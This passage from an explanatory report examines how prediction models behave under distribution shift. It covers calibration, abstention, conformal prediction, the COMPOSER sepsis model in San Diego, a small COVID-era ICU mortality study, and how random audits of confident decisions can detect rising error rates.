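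Later work has found better methods. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of scanner or hospital. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further. Single models also became better calibrated when the data used to correct their probabilities included some unrelated pictures of textures. But better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on familiar images, so a hospital using these methods might get less reliable probabilities when its data had not shifted.

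Declining to predict improves accuracy only if a model tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and calibration doesn't guarantee this because it is an average. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested abstention in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), using satellite images with simulated cloud, blur and sensor noise. On clear images, withholding the least confident 10% of predictions made the rest more accurate. As the distortion grew, the benefit shrank to about zero because the models were confident about many of their errors. Temperature scaling left the calibration error under heavy cloud almost unchanged (0.400 before and 0.403 after, for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images). The researchers trained only a small final layer on top of each pretrained model, so full retraining might have given better results.

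Sometimes a model gets too few answers right for declining to predict to help. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) covers models that pick out names in financial text. On familiar text, 34% of sentences had an error when the model answered all of them, but below 2% did when it answered only the 40% it was most confident about. On the least familiar text, the model made an error in about 95% of sentences, and no measure of confidence could pick out a usefully large group of error-free ones. An organisation then needs to switch the model off, which a case-by-case filter can't do.

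The medical evidence is mixed too. *Evaluating Conformal Reliability of Pathway-Level Transcriptomic Signatures Under Cross-Cohort Shift* (2026) tested models that use gene activity to predict death from sepsis, in groups of patients new to the models. Withholding the uncertain predictions only sometimes improved the models' results on the remaining patients.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction replaces the model's own confidence with a comparison against past cases. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

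1. Set aside a reference group of past cases.
2. Choose a measure of how unusual a case is, and calculate it for every case in the group.
3. Calculate the same measure for the new case.
4. Find the share of reference cases that are at least as unusual as the new one, and decline to predict if that share is too small.

The share is a p-value:

p = (number of reference cases at least as unusual as the new case) / (number of reference cases)

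Suppose a hospital has 1,000 reference patients and only 30 are at least as unusual as a new patient. The new patient's p-value is 0.03, which is below a cut-off of 0.05, so the model declines to predict. If new patients come from the same distribution as the reference group, the model will decline to predict for only about 5% of them.

Another version produces a set of possible answers. The software measures how badly each possible answer fits the case and keeps every answer that isn't too unusual. Coverage is how often the set contains the true answer, and with a 90% target it should be about 90%. A large set means the prediction is uncertain, so an organisation could send that case to a person.

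The 90% guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the reference cases, and the pandemic broke that assumption. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight tasks of filling in details of business orders, such as payment terms, using models trained on orders from before February 2020. Lee set the conformal cut-offs using half of the orders from February to July 2020, then tested coverage on later orders. Coverage was between 73% and almost 100% on five tasks, and between 12% and 22% on the other three.

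On those three tasks the sets also got smaller, so a rule that sent cases with large sets to a person would have sent fewer cases as errors multiplied. Standard drift tests found a shift in all eight tasks but gave almost no indication of which models would fail.

The failures were partly due to how the models worked. At least two of the three that failed relied most on the sales document's number, and document numbers in the later data almost never matched those in the training data. That would be a weakness in any year. But when Lee repeated the test on data from 2018 and 2019, the drops in coverage were 6 to 143 times smaller, which suggests that the pandemic also contributed.

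Lee also tried adaptive conformal inference, which enlarges the sets after they miss the true answer and shrinks them after they include it. This restored much of the lost coverage. On one task, however, the sets grew to include between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible answers, too many to help a clerk choose. The method also needs the true answers soon after each prediction, and many of the organisations in the 2020 cases didn't have them that quickly.

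### How COMPOSER declines a patient

In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) describe a neural network that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour. They trained and tested it on 515,720 patients in six cohorts from intensive care units and emergency departments at UC San Diego Health and Emory University Hospital.

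COMPOSER first condenses a patient's vital signs, blood results and other data into a short list of numbers, h. It then compares h with two reference groups, or "trust sets", one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. The measure of how unusual patient i is adds up the patient's similarity to everyone else in the comparison and reverses the sign:

unusualness of i = −Σ (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖)

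Each term is close to 1 when two patients' numbers follow the same pattern. COMPOSER calculates a p-value for each of its two trust sets and gives a risk score if either p-value is above 0.05. Otherwise, it labels the case "indeterminate" and raises no alarm.

COMPOSER declined far more than 5% of cases. In more than six million hourly checks, it returned "indeterminate" for about 20% of checks on non-septic patients and about 8% of checks on septic patients. This is probably because the trust sets were not a random sample. The researchers selected cases partly by how much data was missing and how wrong the model's score had been. COMPOSER can therefore decline to predict for an ordinary patient who resembles cases it used to get wrong.

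Few septic patients went entirely unscored. In a typical cohort, COMPOSER declined every relevant hourly check for only 1.1% of them.

In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER gave 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network with the same inputs. For a 20-bed unit, that is roughly one an hour instead of six. The reduction was 85% there and 78% in Emory's emergency department. The two networks differed in other ways, so the reduction can't all be attributed to abstention. Positive predictive value in intensive care rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, which is odd because removing most of the false alarms should have raised it much more if both models caught similar shares of septic patients.

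The latest data in the study are from August 2019 to February 2020. COMPOSER did well in those months, and in San Diego's intensive care units it gave 78% fewer false alarms than the Epic Sepsis Model. But the study has no results for COVID-19 patients, so it is unknown how many of them COMPOSER would have declined to make a prediction for.

Declining to predict would have affected staff differently depending on how they interpreted "indeterminate". Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how a clinician should treat such a case differently from one with a low score. If the software gives no alert, nobody reviews the patient. In April 2020 that might have spared nurses many false alarms, but it would also have removed the complaints that led Michigan to act. The researchers suggest tracking the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases and updating the model when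 it changes. The share would be useful because it can be calculated the same day, but a change in it would be as ambiguous as a change in the alert rate.

### COMPOSER in use

The sepsis prediction model COMPOSER went live in two San Diego emergency departments on December 7, 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the two years before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. In-hospital mortality was 9.5% after the launch. A statistical model that adjusted for season, COVID-19 infection and how ill patients were predicted that mortality would have been 11.4% without COMPOSER. The observed rate was 1.9 percentage points lower, a relative difference of 17%.

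This is encouraging but far from proof. The hospitals didn't assign patients at random, and only one of the two departments had a significant fall in deaths. Actual mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The comparison also can't separate the effect of abstention from that of the alerts, which averaged 235 a month. The hospital tracks the model's inputs on a dashboard and measures the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value every two weeks. By the time of the report, neither measure had fallen enough to require retraining.

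A newer version, which began running in the same departments in May 2024, routes some cases by confidence. Scores from 0.5 to 0.75 go to a language model, which searches the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that mimic it (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*). In the first six weeks, positive predictive value was 58%, compared with 25% for COMPOSER alone, and both versions caught 71% of sepsis cases. Higher scores alert the nurses without this check, and would do so even if a new disease had caused them.

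### A small study during the COVID-19 surge

During the pandemic, Epifano, Glass and colleagues compared two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will die (*Deployment of a Robust and Explainable Mortality Prediction Model*, 2023). One was a conventional network with fixed weights. The other was Bayesian, which means it treats each weight as a range of plausible values and uses those ranges to calculate how uncertain its prediction is. The team trained both on nearly 200,000 earlier cases. Clinicians entered 12 values for each new patient on a phone and recorded their own prediction before they saw the models' predictions.

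| | January–November 2021 | January–May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients entered | 59 | 25 |
| Patients with a recorded outcome | 21 | 22 |
| Clinicians' accuracy | 95% | 83% |
| Bayesian network's accuracy | 95% | 83% |
| Conventional network's accuracy | 90% | 75% |

Epifano and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian network matched clinicians and coped better with the shift, but the sample is too small to support this. In 2021 the difference between the two networks was a single patient, and 20 correct predictions out of 21 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 76% to almost 100%. The patients were also unusual, since about 80% of those with a recorded outcome in 2021 died, compared with 8% in the training data. Predicting death for everyone would therefore have been right about 80% of the time. Busy clinicians had to type in the data by hand, and they may have chosen patients they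 were especially worried about.

The Bayesian network's certainty was lower in 2021 than on its training data and returned to normal in 2023, so it did respond to the unfamiliar patients. But the network was right more often in 2021 than in 2023, so its lower certainty did not indicate a period with more errors. The study also began nearly a year after the first wave and did not test whether sending uncertain cases to a person would have prevented errors.

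### Missed errors and too many reviews

A novelty check such as COMPOSER's uses only the patient's inputs, so it can't detect that familiar inputs now mean something different. In the invented hospital, a virus adds 200 patients with the same signs as sepsis. If those signs match the old pattern exactly, a check that declines 5% of familiar patients will decline 5% of the new patients. About 10 of the 210 false alarms will go to a doctor, and the other 200 will go ahead as before.

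If the virus also leaves some unusual trace in the blood results, the check might decline 80% of the newcomers. It would then catch most of the false alarms, but reviews would rise from 50 a month to 200:

0.05 × 800 + 0.80 × 200 = 200

The extra work would come when the hospital was busiest. Even COMPOSER's normal refusals would be too many to review one by one. A 20-bed intensive care unit has 480 hourly checks a day, so a refusal rate of 25% would mean 120 reviews a day. A hospital could instead review each declined patient once a day, or check a sample and then decide whether to keep the model running.

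Abstention would have been most useful when data were missing. Shashikumar and colleagues warn that gaps in a patient's data can produce a falsely reassuring low score, as missing blood tests probably did in Penn's cancer model. Penn could have used a simple rule to withhold the score from every patient with missing blood tests. Based on the published visit counts, this would have meant about 530 reviews a week, up from about 410 before the pandemic. That is a lot of work, but many reviews could have been as simple as ordering a blood test.

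### Auditing confident cases at random

In a random audit, the organisation draws a weekly random sample of the cases the model decided with high confidence, and a person finds out whether each decision was right. Because the sample is random, its error rate estimates the error rate of all confident decisions, even if the model's confidence scores fail to flag the errors.

Suppose an organisation audits 100 cases a week and 5% of confident decisions are normally wrong. It expects five errors, with a standard error of:

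√(100 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 2.18

If the true error rate rises to 20%, the expected count rises to 20, which is (20 − 5) / 2.18 = 6.9 standard errors above normal and far more than chance would explain. An alarm set at 12 errors would go off in about 99% of such weeks and would give a false alarm in normal periods only once every four or five years. Smaller changes take longer to find. At an error rate of 8%, the same alarm would go off in only about one week in ten.

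A much smaller audit can detect the change when most alarms become false. In the invented hospital, checking 20 confident alarms a month would turn up two false ones before the virus and 14 after it. Missed cases are rare, so an increase in them is harder to detect. If the share of low-scoring patients who have sepsis doubled from 1% to 2%, an audit of 100 would find about two cases instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. Hospitals therefore need separate samples of high and low scores, with more of the low ones. Dolin and colleagues also warn that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients, so a hospital may want extra audits for groups at particular risk.

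All these figures assume that the auditor can tell immediately whether each decision was correct. When outcomes take time to appear, some errors in the sample will still look like correct decisions. The table shows how the rise from 5% to 20% would be measured if only some of the errors had been discovered by the time of the count.

| Share of errors known at the count | Expected count before | Expected count after | Rise, in standard errors |
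|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5 | 20 | 6.9 |
| Half | 2.5 | 10 | 4.8 |
| One in ten | 0.5 | 2 | 2.1 |

A crisis can also lengthen the delay before errors are discovered. If half of errors are normally discovered in time to be counted, but only one in eight during a lockdown, then a fourfold rise from 5 errors to 20 leaves the expected count at 2.5, and the rise doesn't appear on the chart.

Waiting for complete outcomes avoids this problem but lets the errors continue. If a model makes 5,000 confident decisions a week, a rise in their error rate from 5% to 20% adds 750 errors a week. With a four-week delay, about 3,000 extra errors will have occurred before the first full count is available.

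An auditor can sometimes check whether a prediction was right before the usual records show it. A bank can phone a customer about a declined payment the same day, and a doctor can examine a patient with a sepsis alert. Predictions of cancer deaths or loan defaults can't be checked this way, so an early audit of those models can check only whether the inputs still make sense, for example whether a low risk score came from good blood results or missing ones.
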